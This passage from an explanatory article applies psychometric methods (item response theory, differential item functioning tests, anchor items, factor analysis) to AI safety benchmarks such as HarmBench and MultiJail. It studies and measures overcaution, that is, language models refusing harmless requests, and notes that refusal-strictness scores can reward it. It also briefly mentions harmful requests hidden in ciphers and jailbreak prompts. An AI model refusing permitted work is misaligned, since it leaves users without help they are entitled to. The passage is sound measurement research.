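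One reason may be a bias toward agreeing. In a separate experiment with another questionnaire, the language models tended to agree both with statements such as "I am extraverted" and with their opposites. On a five-point scale, this bias was 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models, compared with an average near zero among about a million people. The models' BFI-2 answers still looked consistent by Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of reliability, with values from 0.70 to 0.94. Alpha indicates reliability only if the underlying factor model fits, so a safety benchmark with a high alpha could have the same problem.

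The meaning of the factors also depends on who the respondents are. In this study they were 100 roles played by one language model, so the factors describe how its role-playing varies, not how language models differ from each other. Safety comparisons are usually between different models. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) compares 50 language models on 45 questionnaires, which the models answer either as themselves or as a typical human. It finds one dominant dimension across questionnaires on subjects as different as personality, values and well-being. This dimension could be a broad trait or a shared way of answering questionnaires, and Campbell and Fiske's criteria give reason not to assume it is a trait.

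Other researchers have concluded that the human tests are the problem. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that without invariance, either the test is flawed or personality works differently in language models, if it exists there at all. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) develops a questionnaire specifically for language models. One reason it gives is that Xie and colleagues (2025) found that major models refuse to answer nearly 30% of the time on standard human scales, and that translating an item changes scores by 5% to 20%.

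At least one later multigroup test did run. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) used a language model to simulate male and female respondents and compared the two groups. CFI was 0.954 for the configural model, 0.953 with equal loadings, and 0.932 with equal intercepts. The study reports that its hypothesis of invariance was supported but describes the evidence at the scalar step, which tests equal intercepts, as limited. The drop of 0.021 at that step is about twice the usual limit for CFI. However, the chi-square figures imply that RMSEA rose by only about 0.014, just under its limit of 0.015, so the combined rule does not clearly reject equal intercepts. Comparing the averages of the simulated men and women would still call for caution. Equal loadings are also less certain than the small change in CFI suggests. Imposing them raised chi-square by 36.9 on 19 degrees of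 freedom, which, taken at face value, the traditional test would reject at the 1% level.

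## Differential item functioning

When a multigroup analysis rejects invariance, researchers still have to find out which items caused the rejection. They test each item for *differential item functioning* (DIF), which occurs when respondents with the same level of the trait but from different groups have different probabilities of giving a particular response. Organizations that write school exams routinely check new questions for DIF. In a safety benchmark, the respondents are language models, and the groups could be the models of two developers.

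### One- and two-parameter models

Item response theory (IRT) gives the probability of a safe response from the respondent's trait and the item's properties. Its simplest version is the one-parameter logistic model (1PL), also called the Rasch model:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is a language model's trait level, b is the item's difficulty, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. A model whose trait level equals the item's difficulty responds safely half the time. The probability of a safe response is 73% if the trait level is one unit above the difficulty and 27% if it is one unit below.

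The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) gives each item a discrimination, a, as well:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

A higher discrimination makes the probability rise more steeply around the difficulty. If the discrimination a is 2, language models one unit above and one unit below the difficulty respond safely 88% and 12% of the time. If a is 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the item separates the two much less clearly. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses the 2PL to model how 61 configurations of commercial language models responded to jailbreak prompts. It uses the 2PL rather than the 1PL because the 2PL did better on standard criteria that weigh fit against complexity.

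The 2PL is a one-factor model in different notation. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of the field, write it in logits:

logit P(safe) = aθ + d, where d = −ab

The discrimination a acts as the loading and d as the intercept. In the threshold notation for pass-or-fail items, a corresponds to λ/σ and b to τ/λ, except that a is about 1.7 times as large because the logistic curve is wider than the normal one. So if the residuals vary more in one group, its items will have lower discriminations even if the loadings are the same.

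In the previous section's invented example, the chat items have a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of −2. The summarization items have the same discrimination but a difficulty of −0.5. In the version with the weaker loading, their discrimination is 0.3 and their difficulty is about −1.7.

### Differences in the item and differences in the trait

Groups can have different pass rates on an item because they differ in the trait it measures. Psychometricians call this difference *impact*. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, distinguish impact from DIF by pointing to the need to "compare the comparable".

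Suppose language models with a low trait level respond safely to an item 40% of the time and those with a high level do so 90% of the time, whichever developer made them. If developer A has 30 responses from high-trait models and 10 from low-trait ones, we expect 31 of its 40 responses to be safe. If developer B has the reverse mix, we expect 21 of 40. The expected rates differ by 25 percentage points, but the item has no DIF because models with the same trait level are equally likely to respond safely.

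Researchers first called these differences "item bias". Zumbo, in a history of the field, describes how they adopted the neutral term DIF instead as they began to separate impact from bias.

DIF is *uniform* if only the difficulty differs between groups. In the invented example, moving from chat to summarization with an unchanged loading multiplies the odds of an unsafe response by e^1.5, or about 4.5, at every trait level. DIF is *non-uniform* if the discrimination differs, so that the odds ratio depends on the trait level. With the weaker loading, summarization multiplies the odds of an unsafe response by 9.0 for a language model at +1 but by only 2.2 for one at −1. The two formats' response curves would cross at about −2.1, so summarization would be the easier format only for very unsafe models. Wallin and Huang point out that the curves need not cross anywhere in the range that matters.

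### The Mantel-Haenszel test

The Mantel-Haenszel test is a way to compare two groups after sorting respondents into bands of similar trait level. Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied it to test questions. It requires no IRT model. The analyst

1. sorts the language models into bands, usually by their total score on the benchmark;
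2. counts the safe and unsafe responses to one item in each band, separately for each developer;
3. combines the bands into a single odds ratio.

Here is an invented result for one item, with 20 responses from each developer in each band.

| Band | A safe | A unsafe | B safe | B unsafe | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low trait | 8 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 2.7 |
| High trait | 18 | 2 | 14 | 6 | 3.9 |

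To get the common odds ratio, the analyst multiplies A's safe responses by B's unsafe ones in each band, divides by the number of responses in the band, and adds up the results. The same sum with safe and unsafe swapped is the denominator:

(8 × 16/40 + 18 × 6/40) / (12 × 4/40 + 2 × 14/40) = 5.9 / 1.9 ≈ 3.1

Among models with similar total scores, the odds of a safe response are about three times as high for developer A's models. Educational testers convert this odds ratio to a "delta" scale by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35, which gives −2.66 here. The minus sign means the item favors A, the reference group.

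Under the usual labels, given in *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025), a delta below 1 in absolute value is negligible and one of 1.5 or more is large. The delta in the example is well above 1.5 in absolute value, but the label "large" also requires the absolute value to be significantly greater than 1. With only 80 responses, the standard error is about 1.3 and the 95% interval runs from about −5.2 to −0.1, so an exam board would classify this item as intermediate. That interval is too narrow if several responses come from the same model.

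Two bands are also very few. *"Thin" Versus "Thick" in the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure for Detecting DIF* (Allen and Donoghue, 1992) compared matching on each total score with matching on pooled scores. Pooling puts more respondents in each band, but the groups can still differ in the trait within a band. If A's models are one unit safer than B's inside each band, an item with a discrimination of 1 will have an odds ratio of about 2.7 without any DIF. Such a difference within bands could account for nearly all of the effect in the example.

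Total scores are an imperfect stand-in for the trait, though under the Rasch model they contain all the information that the responses hold about it. Zwick (1989), in *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?*, recalls Holland and Thayer's proof that, under this model, items with identical curves in both groups satisfy the Mantel-Haenszel test's hypothesis of no DIF. Wallin and Huang explain that the proof does not hold under the 2PL, so a difference in the trait between the groups can lead the test to flag items that have no DIF.

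### Logistic regression and Lord's chi-square

The Mantel-Haenszel test can miss non-uniform DIF, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose A's models pass an item 10 times out of 20 in each band, while B's pass it 5 times out of 20 in the low band and 15 out of 20 in the high band. The odds ratio is 3 in the low band and 1/3 in the high band, and the combined ratio is 1.

Logistic regression can detect this pattern. The analyst predicts the response to one item from the matching score S, the group G (0 for A, 1 for B) and their product:

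logit P(safe) = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃SG

The analyst starts with S alone, then adds G and then SG, checking each time whether the fit improves by more than chance would explain. An improvement from G indicates uniform DIF, and one from SG indicates non-uniform DIF. In the main example, with S coded 0 for the low band and 1 for the high one, adding G gives the same odds ratio of about 3.1. The SG coefficient is −0.37 with a standard error of 1.15, so there is no sign of non-uniform DIF. In the example where the differences cancel, the SG coefficient is 2.2 with a standard error of 0.97, which is significant at the 5% level. In practice S would be a total score with many values, which avoids the problem of wide bands.

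Lord's chi-square compares the item's IRT parameters directly. The analyst estimates the parameters separately in each group, puts both sets on a common scale, and tests whether they differ by more than their uncertainty allows. For the 1PL, *DIF detection*, a note on the Rasch model, gives the statistic

z = (b₁ − b₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the two difficulties. The square of z is Lord's chi-square with one degree of freedom. If an item has a difficulty of −1.0 in one group and −0.2 in the other, with standard errors of 0.3 and 0.4, z is −1.6 and its square is 2.56. That is below 3.84, the usual limit at the 5% level.

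For the 2PL, the analyst tests difficulty and discrimination together:

χ² = (v₁ − v₂)ᵀ (Σ₁ + Σ₂)⁻¹ (v₁ − v₂)

Each v holds the item's two parameters in one group, and each Σ holds the variances and covariance of their estimates. The statistic has two degrees of freedom and a 5% critical value of 5.99. It can detect both uniform and non-uniform DIF.

Using the 1PL when items differ in discrimination causes false flags. *DIF detection* notes that highly discriminating items then seem to favor the stronger group. This matters for comparisons of developers, whose models often differ in overall safety. But estimating each item's discrimination in each group takes more data. Maeda and Lu say that DIF analysis needs at least hundreds of respondents per group, and few developers have released close to that many language models.

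### Anchor items

All three tests must identify equally safe language models, and the only evidence for that is usually the benchmark itself. If every item is harder for B's models by the same amount, their total scores fall. The Mantel-Haenszel test then matches them with less safe models from A and flags no item.

The IRT equations make the problem exact. Let δ be the amount by which an item's intercept is higher for B than for A:

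logit P(safe) = aθ + d + δ

Adding a constant c to the trait of every model from B and subtracting ac from δ for every item leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Data from separate groups therefore cannot distinguish DIF that all items share from a difference in safety. If all items have equal discriminations, the data identify only how much more one item shifts than another. If one item shifts by 0.6 more than a second, at least one of them has DIF, but we cannot tell which.

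To resolve this, the analyst assumes that δ is zero for one or more *anchor items*, which puts the groups on one scale. Wallin and Huang illustrate the danger of this assumption with five Rasch items. The first three have no DIF, and the last two are easier for the second group. The table shows their example along with a third solution, in which the shifts are set to average zero.

| | True values | Item 5 as anchor | Average shift set to zero |
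|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1 to 3 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.28 |
| Item 4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.32 |
| Item 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Change in the group's estimated trait | 0 | +0.8 | +0.28 |

All three columns fit the responses equally well. With item 5 as the anchor, the three sound items appear to have substantial DIF in the opposite direction, the worst item appears to have none, and the second group looks 0.8 units safer than it is. Using several anchors at once gives some protection, because one bad anchor will generally make the model fit worse.

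Analysts who don't know any sound items in advance often use *purification*. They start with all items as anchors, test each one, remove the flagged items from the anchor set, and repeat until the set stops changing. Suppose they flag any item whose shift differs from the anchors' average by more than 0.4, and that there is no random error. In the five-item example, the average is 0.28, so they remove item 5. The average of the remaining four is 0.15, so they also remove item 4, which leaves the three sound items as anchors.

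Now suppose the true shifts are 0, 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The average is 0.42, so the rule removes the two sound items. The other three average 0.7 and lie close together, so the procedure stops with an anchor set in which every item has DIF. The procedure is circular because the anchors determine which items look deviant, and those items determine the next anchors. In *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) mention that when several items have DIF, they can hide one another (masking) or make sound items look bad (swamping). Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013) found in a simulation study, *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures in Mantel-Haenszel DIF Analysis*, that purification does not always make the results more accurate.

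Studies of language models have chosen their anchors in several ways:

- Zhang and colleagues computed Lord's chi-square between English and each other language and took the 40 prompts with the lowest averages. They assumed that DIF for these prompts is close to zero, rather than exactly zero.
- Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, worked with translated mathematics and knowledge questions. Their anchors were the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages.
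- Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for DIF between families of open models such as Llama and Qwen. They ran three rounds of purification on models from one half of the organizations and used the resulting items to score models from the other half.

Splitting the data, as Zheng and Yang did, prevents chance results in one half from influencing scores in the other, but it doesn't remove the circularity, because DIF that most items share would be present in both halves. Stable ranks can't rule out shared DIF either, because they don't change when every item becomes harder by the same amount.

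Instead of using anchors, Chen and colleagues assume that the correct solution, among the equivalent ones, is the one with the smallest sum of absolute DIF effects. If all items have the same discrimination, choosing this solution sets the median effect to zero. The assumption is correct whenever more than half of the items have no DIF, and can also be correct with fewer if the remaining effects go in both directions. When it holds, the method gives valid confidence intervals and p-values for each item, which purification does not guarantee. The method recovers the true values in the first five-item example but fails in the second, where the median effect is 0.6.

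Chen and colleagues defend the assumption for school exams, where experts can review only a small number of flagged questions. It is harder to defend for a change of task framing, which could easily shift most items in the same direction. No method that relies on most items being sound will detect such a shift.

### When a flagged item is not biased

An item can fail every DIF test and still belong in the benchmark. Suppose a benchmark defines safety as refusing dangerous requests and refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, but only one of its 50 items is about copyright. Matching language models on total score then mostly matches them on dangerous requests. Suppose also that developer A has trained its models to protect copyright and developer B has not, so that A's models are one unit higher on this second trait than B's models with the same total score.

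Suppose the logit of a safe response to the copyright item equals the second trait, which is +0.5 for A's models and −0.5 for B's. A's models then pass the item 62% of the time and B's pass it 38% of the time. The odds ratio is 2.7 and delta is −2.35, again in the large range. But two models with the same levels of both traits have the same chance of passing, whoever made them, so the item has no DIF once models are matched on the whole construct. Removing it would make the benchmark worse, because it is the only item that shows a real weakness of B's models.

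The numbers would be the same if the second trait were irrelevant to safety. Suppose the item hides a harmful request in a cipher, and B's models decode it more often and answer it, while A's models fail to understand it and are scored as safe. This item does favor A unfairly if the benchmark is meant to measure willingness to refuse. Deciding whether a flagged item is biased therefore requires a definition of safety, which no DIF statistic can provide.

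The makers of a benchmark could then excuse any flagged item by naming a second trait afterwards. They can guard against this by defining the traits in advance, writing several items for each, and checking whether the flags disappear when models are matched on the relevant trait. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) matched models within narrower parts of the HarmBench safety benchmark, and most flags between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models disappeared. The check is not conclusive, because if all the items for one trait favor the same developer for a bad reason, matching on those items hides the problem.

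Legitimate second traits seem to be common in school exams. Maeda and Lu trained a language model on about 42,000 English and mathematics questions to predict DIF from the wording, then identified the words behind its predictions. Many of these words belonged to minor topics that the exams cover on purpose. They think this may be why expert reviewers so often find nothing wrong with flagged questions.

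*Differential Item Functioning*, an online tutorial with the same title as Wallin and Huang's review, calls DIF necessary but not sufficient for item bias. DIF is not sufficient, for the reasons above. It is necessary in principle, but an item can be biased without showing detectable DIF, because a bias shared by all items produces no flags.

The benchmark's makers can remove a flagged item, correct a bad translation, or keep the item and give it separate parameters in each group. Wallin and Huang note that separate parameters preserve the item's information about differences within each group, while removal narrows what the benchmark covers.

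### Paired responses

The three tests were designed for separate groups of respondents. When the same language models answer an item in both chat and summarization, their responses are paired, and each model can serve as its own match.

The Mantel-Haenszel formula simplifies when each language model gets its own band, with one response per format. A model that is safe in both formats or unsafe in both adds nothing to either sum, so the odds ratio is the number of models that are safe only in chat divided by the number that are safe only in summarization. Suppose that of 30 models, 15 are safe in both formats, 6 in neither, 8 only in chat and 1 only in summarization. The odds ratio is 8. If the format made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 would occur about 4% of the time. Treating the same data as 60 unrelated responses gives an odds ratio of only 2.9, because it mixes models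 with very different trait levels.

An odds ratio of 8 includes any effect that summarization has on all items, so it is not by itself evidence of DIF. To isolate DIF, the analyst has to compare this item's ratio with the other items' ratios. If those are also around 8, the item is typical and the format is harder overall.

Lord's chi-square also needs a correction. When both difficulty estimates come from the same models, their errors are usually correlated, and the variance of the difference is s₁² + s₂² − 2 cov(b₁, b₂). In the earlier example, with difficulties of −1.0 and −0.2, a correlation of 0.6 between the errors would reduce the standard error of the difference from 0.5 to 0.33. The z statistic would then change from −1.6 to −2.5, which is significant. An analyst who ignores the pairing will therefore tend to miss real DIF.

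Pairing can also isolate the judge's effect. *Introduction to aiDIF* describes software that takes human and AI scores for the same test and checks whether switching to AI scoring changes item difficulties more for one group than for another. If a person and an automatic judge score the same responses from two developers' models, any such difference must come from the scoring.

With paired responses, anchors are unnecessary if safety is defined as a single property of a language model, because the average shift across items then measures the effect of the condition. If models can be more or less safe in each condition, the ambiguity returns. Zhang and colleagues allow for this in their comparison of languages, where the logit of a safe response is

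α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]

In this formula, α is the prompt's discrimination, θ is the language model's safety in English, and β is the prompt's difficulty in English. For another language, δ is the change in the model's safety, γ is the added difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is the individual prompt's DIF. Adding 0.5 to γ for Swahili and to every model's δ in Swahili leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The analyst therefore cannot tell from the responses alone whether the models are safer in Swahili or the Swahili prompts are easier, and must rely on assumptions to separate the two. A change in γ can also be offset by a change in the average τ, so Zhang and colleagues need anchor prompts even though the same 61 configurations answer in every language.

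## Whether safety scores reflect one trait or several

The tests in the last two sections work only if the analyst knows how many traits a benchmark measures. Multigroup factor analysis fits the same factors in every group before it compares loadings and intercepts. DIF tests match language models on a trait before they compare responses to an item. If the benchmark measures two traits and the analyst assumes one, the matched models may still differ on one of the two traits.

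In an extreme hypothetical case, a benchmark has 50 harmful requests, which a language model should refuse, and 50 harmless requests that only look harmful, which it should answer. A model that refuses everything scores 50%, and so does a model that refuses nothing. Because their totals match, a differential item functioning (DIF) test would treat the two as equally safe and then find that they respond differently to all 100 items. The items may be good, but the total score doesn't show that one model refuses too much and the other too little.

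Comparisons between formats are also less reliable, because the same items can rank models on different traits in each format. Suppose nearly every model passes the harmful half of this benchmark in chat. Total scores in chat then differ mostly because some models are too cautious. If nearly every model passes the harmless half in summarization, total scores there differ mostly because some models are not cautious enough.

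Three teams counted the traits that safety scores reflect in 2026 and got different answers. The first found three traits across eight benchmarks, the second found more than one in HarmBench alone, and the third found a single dominant trait in a multilingual benchmark.

### Eight benchmarks and three factors

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected replies from up to 192 chat models to eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. They fitted a separate two-parameter logistic (2PL) model to each benchmark, which gave every chat model eight trait estimates. They then ran a factor analysis on the estimates for the 134 chat models that had a valid score on every item.

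One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32 where the usual limit is 0.06. Two factors explained 69%, with a CFI of 0.88. Three explained 77% and reached a CFI of 0.97, above the usual minimum of 0.95. The team named the three factors after the benchmarks that load on them:

- *Refusal strictness* combines HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which all reward refusing harmful requests, with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. OR-Bench-Hard loads in the opposite direction.
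- *Truthfulness* combines TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods, with Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests.
- *Contextual harm* combines AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, with the health benchmark Health-ORSC.

Refusal strictness is the best supported of the three traits. Trait estimates from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and both correlate with OR-Bench-Hard at about −0.7. Language models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, as in the invented benchmark above. A stricter model is therefore safer only if safety means refusing, regardless of how that affects ordinary users.

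As published, scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard have an average correlation of −0.18 with one another, so they largely cancel out when averaged. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raises the average correlation to 0.78. The resulting average measures one thing consistently, but it rewards models for refusing harmless requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that any combined score reflects a decision about how much each kind of error matters, and that evaluators should justify the weights they choose.

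The evidence for exactly three factors is weaker. RMSEA improves with each added factor but never reaches its limit. Parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more than the corresponding factor in random data, gives three factors in one version and two in another. The team also fitted multidimensional IRT models to the individual responses and checked how well they predicted language models left out of the fitting. A second dimension improved the log-likelihood by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. BIC, which penalizes extra parameters heavily, was best with two dimensions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard only "at least two" as a robust conclusion and use three to describe the finer structure.

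Two of the factors are also based on only two benchmarks each. The contextual harm factor essentially reflects the correlation of 0.58 between AdvBench and Health-ORSC, and the truthfulness factor the correlation of 0.52 between TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer. Either factor could instead come from something else its two benchmarks have in common.

### Direct, embedded and copyright requests

Stewart and colleagues asked whether even a single benchmark measures one trait. They searched HELM Safety, a Stanford University leaderboard, for a trait they call harmful refusal, the tendency to decline dangerous or forbidden requests. Four of the leaderboard's datasets could plausibly measure it. Three are saturated, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%, which left only HarmBench, where the average is 67%.

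The data cover 81 language models and 398 items. Of these, 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 embed a harmful request in a longer context, and 100 ask for copyrighted text. Two language models scored every reply on a five-point scale, and a reply passed only if both gave it the top score.

The team hid a fifth of the responses, fitted various IRT models to the rest, and scored each model's predictions of the hidden responses by *log-loss*. This is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome, so lower is better. Always predicting the overall pass rate of 67% would give a log-loss of about 0.63.

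| IRT model | Traits | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2PL | 1 | 0.470 |
| Rasch (equal discriminations) | 1 | 0.330 |
| 2PL with a minimum pass rate per item | 1 | 0.322 |
| 2PL, items free to load on any trait | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Rasch, one trait per request type | 3 | 0.263 |
| 2PL, one trait per request type | 3 | 0.258 |
| 2PL, one trait per harm topic | 7 | 0.255 |

The 0.470 should not count as evidence against a single trait. The Rasch model is a special case of the 2PL, so a well-fitted 2PL cannot have a much higher log-loss than the Rasch model on the data used to fit them. Yet the fit statistics that Stewart and colleagues report imply an average log-loss on those data of about 0.47 for the one-trait 2PL and 0.31 for the Rasch model. The fitting procedure evidently failed to find a good solution for the 2PL.

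The other comparisons don't have this problem. Compared with the best one-trait model, separating the request types lowers log-loss from 0.322 to 0.258. When both models are Rasch models, it lowers log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263. The geometric mean of the probability given to the actual response rises from about 72% to 77%. The improvement appeared in all five random splits of the data. The number of traits is less certain, since models with three and seven traits predict about equally well.

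Copyright is the most distinct of the request types. The traits for direct and embedded requests correlate at 0.785, but the copyright trait correlates at only 0.451 with the direct trait and 0.603 with the embedded one. If the traits are normally distributed, two randomly chosen language models would rank in the same order on direct and embedded requests about 79% of the time, and on direct and copyright requests about 65% of the time. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorized the text in training, which has little to do with recognizing a dangerous request.

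They then checked whether the copyright items explain the whole result. Without those items, a 2PL with separate traits for direct and embedded requests had a log-loss of 0.278, compared with 0.293 for a 2PL with one trait. The two-trait model had the lower log-loss in all five splits, but the 0.015 difference is much smaller than the 0.064 difference between the three-trait model and the best one-trait model on the full set. They report no Rasch fit for the reduced set, so we can't tell whether some of the one-trait 2PL's earlier problems recurred here. Direct and embedded requests may well measure slightly different things, but most of the evidence against a single HarmBench trait comes from the copyright items.

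### What happens to the developer differences

The HarmBench data show a pattern similar to the previous section's invented copyright example, in which a second trait looked like DIF. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, sorted into three bands by their estimated trait. The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 13 items when they matched the models on a single HarmBench trait, but only one when they matched within direct, embedded and copyright requests separately. A logistic regression flagged 17 items with the single trait and 2 with separate traits.

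These counts use a strict threshold, chosen by simulation so that a benchmark without any DIF would have only a 5% chance of producing any flags. The team also reports a looser threshold, under which each item without DIF has a 5% chance of being flagged, so about 20 of the 398 items should be flagged by chance. At this threshold, the Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 94 items when matching on the single trait and 50 when matching on separate traits. Because 50 is still well above 20, matching on separate traits seems to remove only part of the developer difference.

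Even the part of the difference that disappeared may have been real, because matching models on the tested items hides any difference common to all the items. Stewart and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the developers' models behave alike. They also note that models from one developer share training methods, which may have inflated the original count of 13 flags.

Closed and open models differ far more in their overall results, with closed models passing 77.6% of the items and open models 50.7%. Yet no item was flagged for DIF at the strict threshold, whether the analysis used one trait or several. Psychometricians call this impact without DIF, as far as a sample of this size can show it.

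### One dominant factor

Before they could compare languages, Zhang and colleagues had to check whether a single trait could explain the responses of their 61 configurations to MultiJail, which has 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages. They ran a factor analysis and compared the first two *eigenvalues*, which measure how much of the variation in the responses lies along each dimension. They would accept a single trait if the first eigenvalue was more than 3 times the second. The ratio was 7.37 on MultiJail and 3.31 on a second benchmark, XSafety, which they call borderline.

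This result can be consistent with the HarmBench result, despite the apparent contradiction, because a second dimension can improve prediction even when the first is dominant. A ratio of eigenvalues tests whether one dimension dominates, while a log-loss comparison tests whether adding a second improves prediction at all.

The size of this effect is easy to work out for a simple case. Suppose a long benchmark has two halves of equal length, each half measures one trait, and the traits correlate at ρ. Ignoring noise, the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second is

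(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

A ratio of 3 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, so two traits that correlate more strongly than that would be classed as one. Two traits with a correlation of 0.76 would produce MultiJail's ratio of 7.37, and the correlation of 0.785 between direct and embedded requests in HarmBench would give a ratio of 8.3. MultiJail's result therefore doesn't rule out a second trait of the kind that Stewart and colleagues found.

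The items differ as well. MultiJail covers 18 categories of harm, from theft to self-harm, but its prompts are mostly direct questions. It has no copyright section, no test of truthfulness and no separate set of harmless requests to catch overcautious models. Zhang and colleagues say that language models refuse different harms through a shared mechanism, but by different harms they mean different topics. HarmBench scores are also related across topics. Apart from copyright, its harm domains mostly correlate between about 0.65 and 0.85. Six equally long domains that all correlated at 0.75 would give an eigenvalue ratio of 19.

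The choice of language models could also strengthen the first factor. The 61 configurations come from only 16 closed models, each run at up to four settings, and 16 of the 61 belong to xAI's Grok family. Attack success rates range from 5.3% to 28.1% within that family and from 2.3% to 11.8% among the others. If one group of models fails many kinds of items more often than the rest, those items will correlate, whatever the reason for the failures. Repeating the factor analysis without Grok would show how much that family strengthens the first factor. The other two studies used larger and more varied pools, including many open models.

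The borderline figure for XSafety may partly reflect noise. Zhang and colleagues collected ten replies per prompt for MultiJail but only one for XSafety. When they simulated a benchmark that measured only one trait, the first dimension explained 24% of the variance with one reply per prompt and 73% with ten. XSafety could therefore have a lower ratio even if both benchmarks measured a single trait equally well.

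Zhang and colleagues find further support in research suggesting that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a language model's internal activity. But factor analysis describes how models differ from each other. If every model refused using one such direction, but only some activated it for copyright requests, factor analysis would still show two traits.

The three studies therefore agree more than their headlines suggest. One trait seems a reasonable approximation for dangerous requests that differ only in topic. The approximation is less accurate when a benchmark adds requests embedded in longer texts, and it fails when the same score also covers copyright or overcaution.

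### Traits or scoring methods

The three factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found may reflect the kind of judge each benchmark uses rather than separate safety traits. Their list of benchmarks includes the judge used for each, and grouping the benchmarks by kind of judge gives nearly the same groups as the factors.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | Language model |
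| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Trained classifier |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Text-similarity program |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Search for fixed phrases |

Identifying refusals by searching for fixed phrases could create a factor by itself. Some language models refuse in stock wording such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", while others change the subject or explain why the request is dangerous. A phrase search would miss many refusals of the second kind on both AdvBench and Health-ORSC, and a judge that reads the whole reply would not. Scores on the two benchmarks would then correlate because of the models' phrasing. They would still correlate with refusal strictness, since a model has to refuse before it can do so in stock wording, and the two factors do correlate at 0.65. Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of judges, described earlier, shows how much the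 results of a phrase search can differ from those of a judge that reads the whole reply.

The content of the benchmarks doesn't explain the grouping very well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues list AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer as tests of refusing harmful requests, as they do HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer should therefore load on refusal strictness, but one was grouped with a health benchmark and the other with TruthfulQA. "Contextual harm" is also not an obvious name for a factor that includes AdvBench.

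The overlap could be a coincidence. If eight benchmarks were sorted at random into groups of four, two and two, the two that use phrase searches would form a pair one time in 14. The whole table would come out as it did one time in 210, but only if the classifier and the text-similarity program count as the same kind of judge, which is a generous assumption. Both figures also make the rival explanation look stronger than it is, because the pattern was noticed only after the results were known.

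The paper's appendices do not settle the matter, because none of them reports the factors after scoring all the benchmarks with a common judge. The IRT analysis of individual responses yields much the same structure, but it uses the same judges' scores, so any effect of the judges is still in the data. Another appendix suggests that a lenient judge may explain an oddity in the HarmBench results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that the factor names summarize patterns of loadings and are not validated constructs.

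Rescoring the original replies, if they have been kept, would separate the two explanations without requiring new ones. Researchers could give the AdvBench and Health-ORSC replies to the kind of language-model judge used for HarmBench, and run a phrase search on the replies from HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB. If AdvBench then joins the refusal strictness factor, the third factor came from the scoring. If AdvBench and Health-ORSC stay together under both scoring methods, the third factor reflects something about the requests. Scoring every reply both ways would be better still, because it would produce the full table of traits by methods that Campbell and Fiske recommended.

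This argument applies less strongly to refusal strictness, but it still applies. Language models judge the responses on all four of its benchmarks. A judge that tends to mistake other responses for refusals would raise scores on HarmBench and lower them on OR-Bench-Hard. If it made this mistake more often with some models than with others, it would produce a negative correlation even among models that behave alike. Still, the errors would have to be very large to produce correlations as strong as 0.89 and −0.7.

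Differences in general ability could also explain much of the truthfulness factor, since the models in the pool range from 1 billion to about a trillion parameters. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* classifies it as a test of knowledge.

### Benchmarks that share a label

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* tests such explanations on a larger scale, with 53 language models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety. The researchers grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as refusal, bias or reasoning. They then applied Campbell and Fiske's criteria of *convergent validity* (benchmarks for the same concept agree) and *discriminant validity* (benchmarks for different concepts agree less). They dropped four saturated benchmarks and four whose results depended on whether a model followed the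 required answer format.

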